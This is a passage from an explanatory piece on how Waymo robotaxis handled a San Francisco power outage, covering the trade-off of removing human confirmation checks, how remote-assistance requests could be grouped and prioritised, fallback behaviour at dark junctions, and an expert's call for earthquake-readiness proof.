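According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. The company is now adapting them to its larger fleet, and its cars will receive information about power outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it removes some human checks, so a car's misjudgement is more likely to go uncorrected. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the checks prevented mistakes,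 and Waymo's account does not include that figure.

Besides adding staff or removing checks, an operator could use software to group requests with the same cause, so that one person's decision about a blackout applies to hundreds of cars. The software could also put the most dangerous requests first. Every request needs a fallback in case no answer comes in time. Waiting in place may be safe for a car's passengers, but at a busy junction the car blocks everyone else, including emergency vehicles. Pulling over is better if there is room, but there may not be enough for hundreds of cars at once.

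A blackout is also a fairly mild test. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies autonomous vehicles, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could block the roads where cars would pull over and cut their connection to the people who answer their requests, so the fallback would have to work without those roads or those people.
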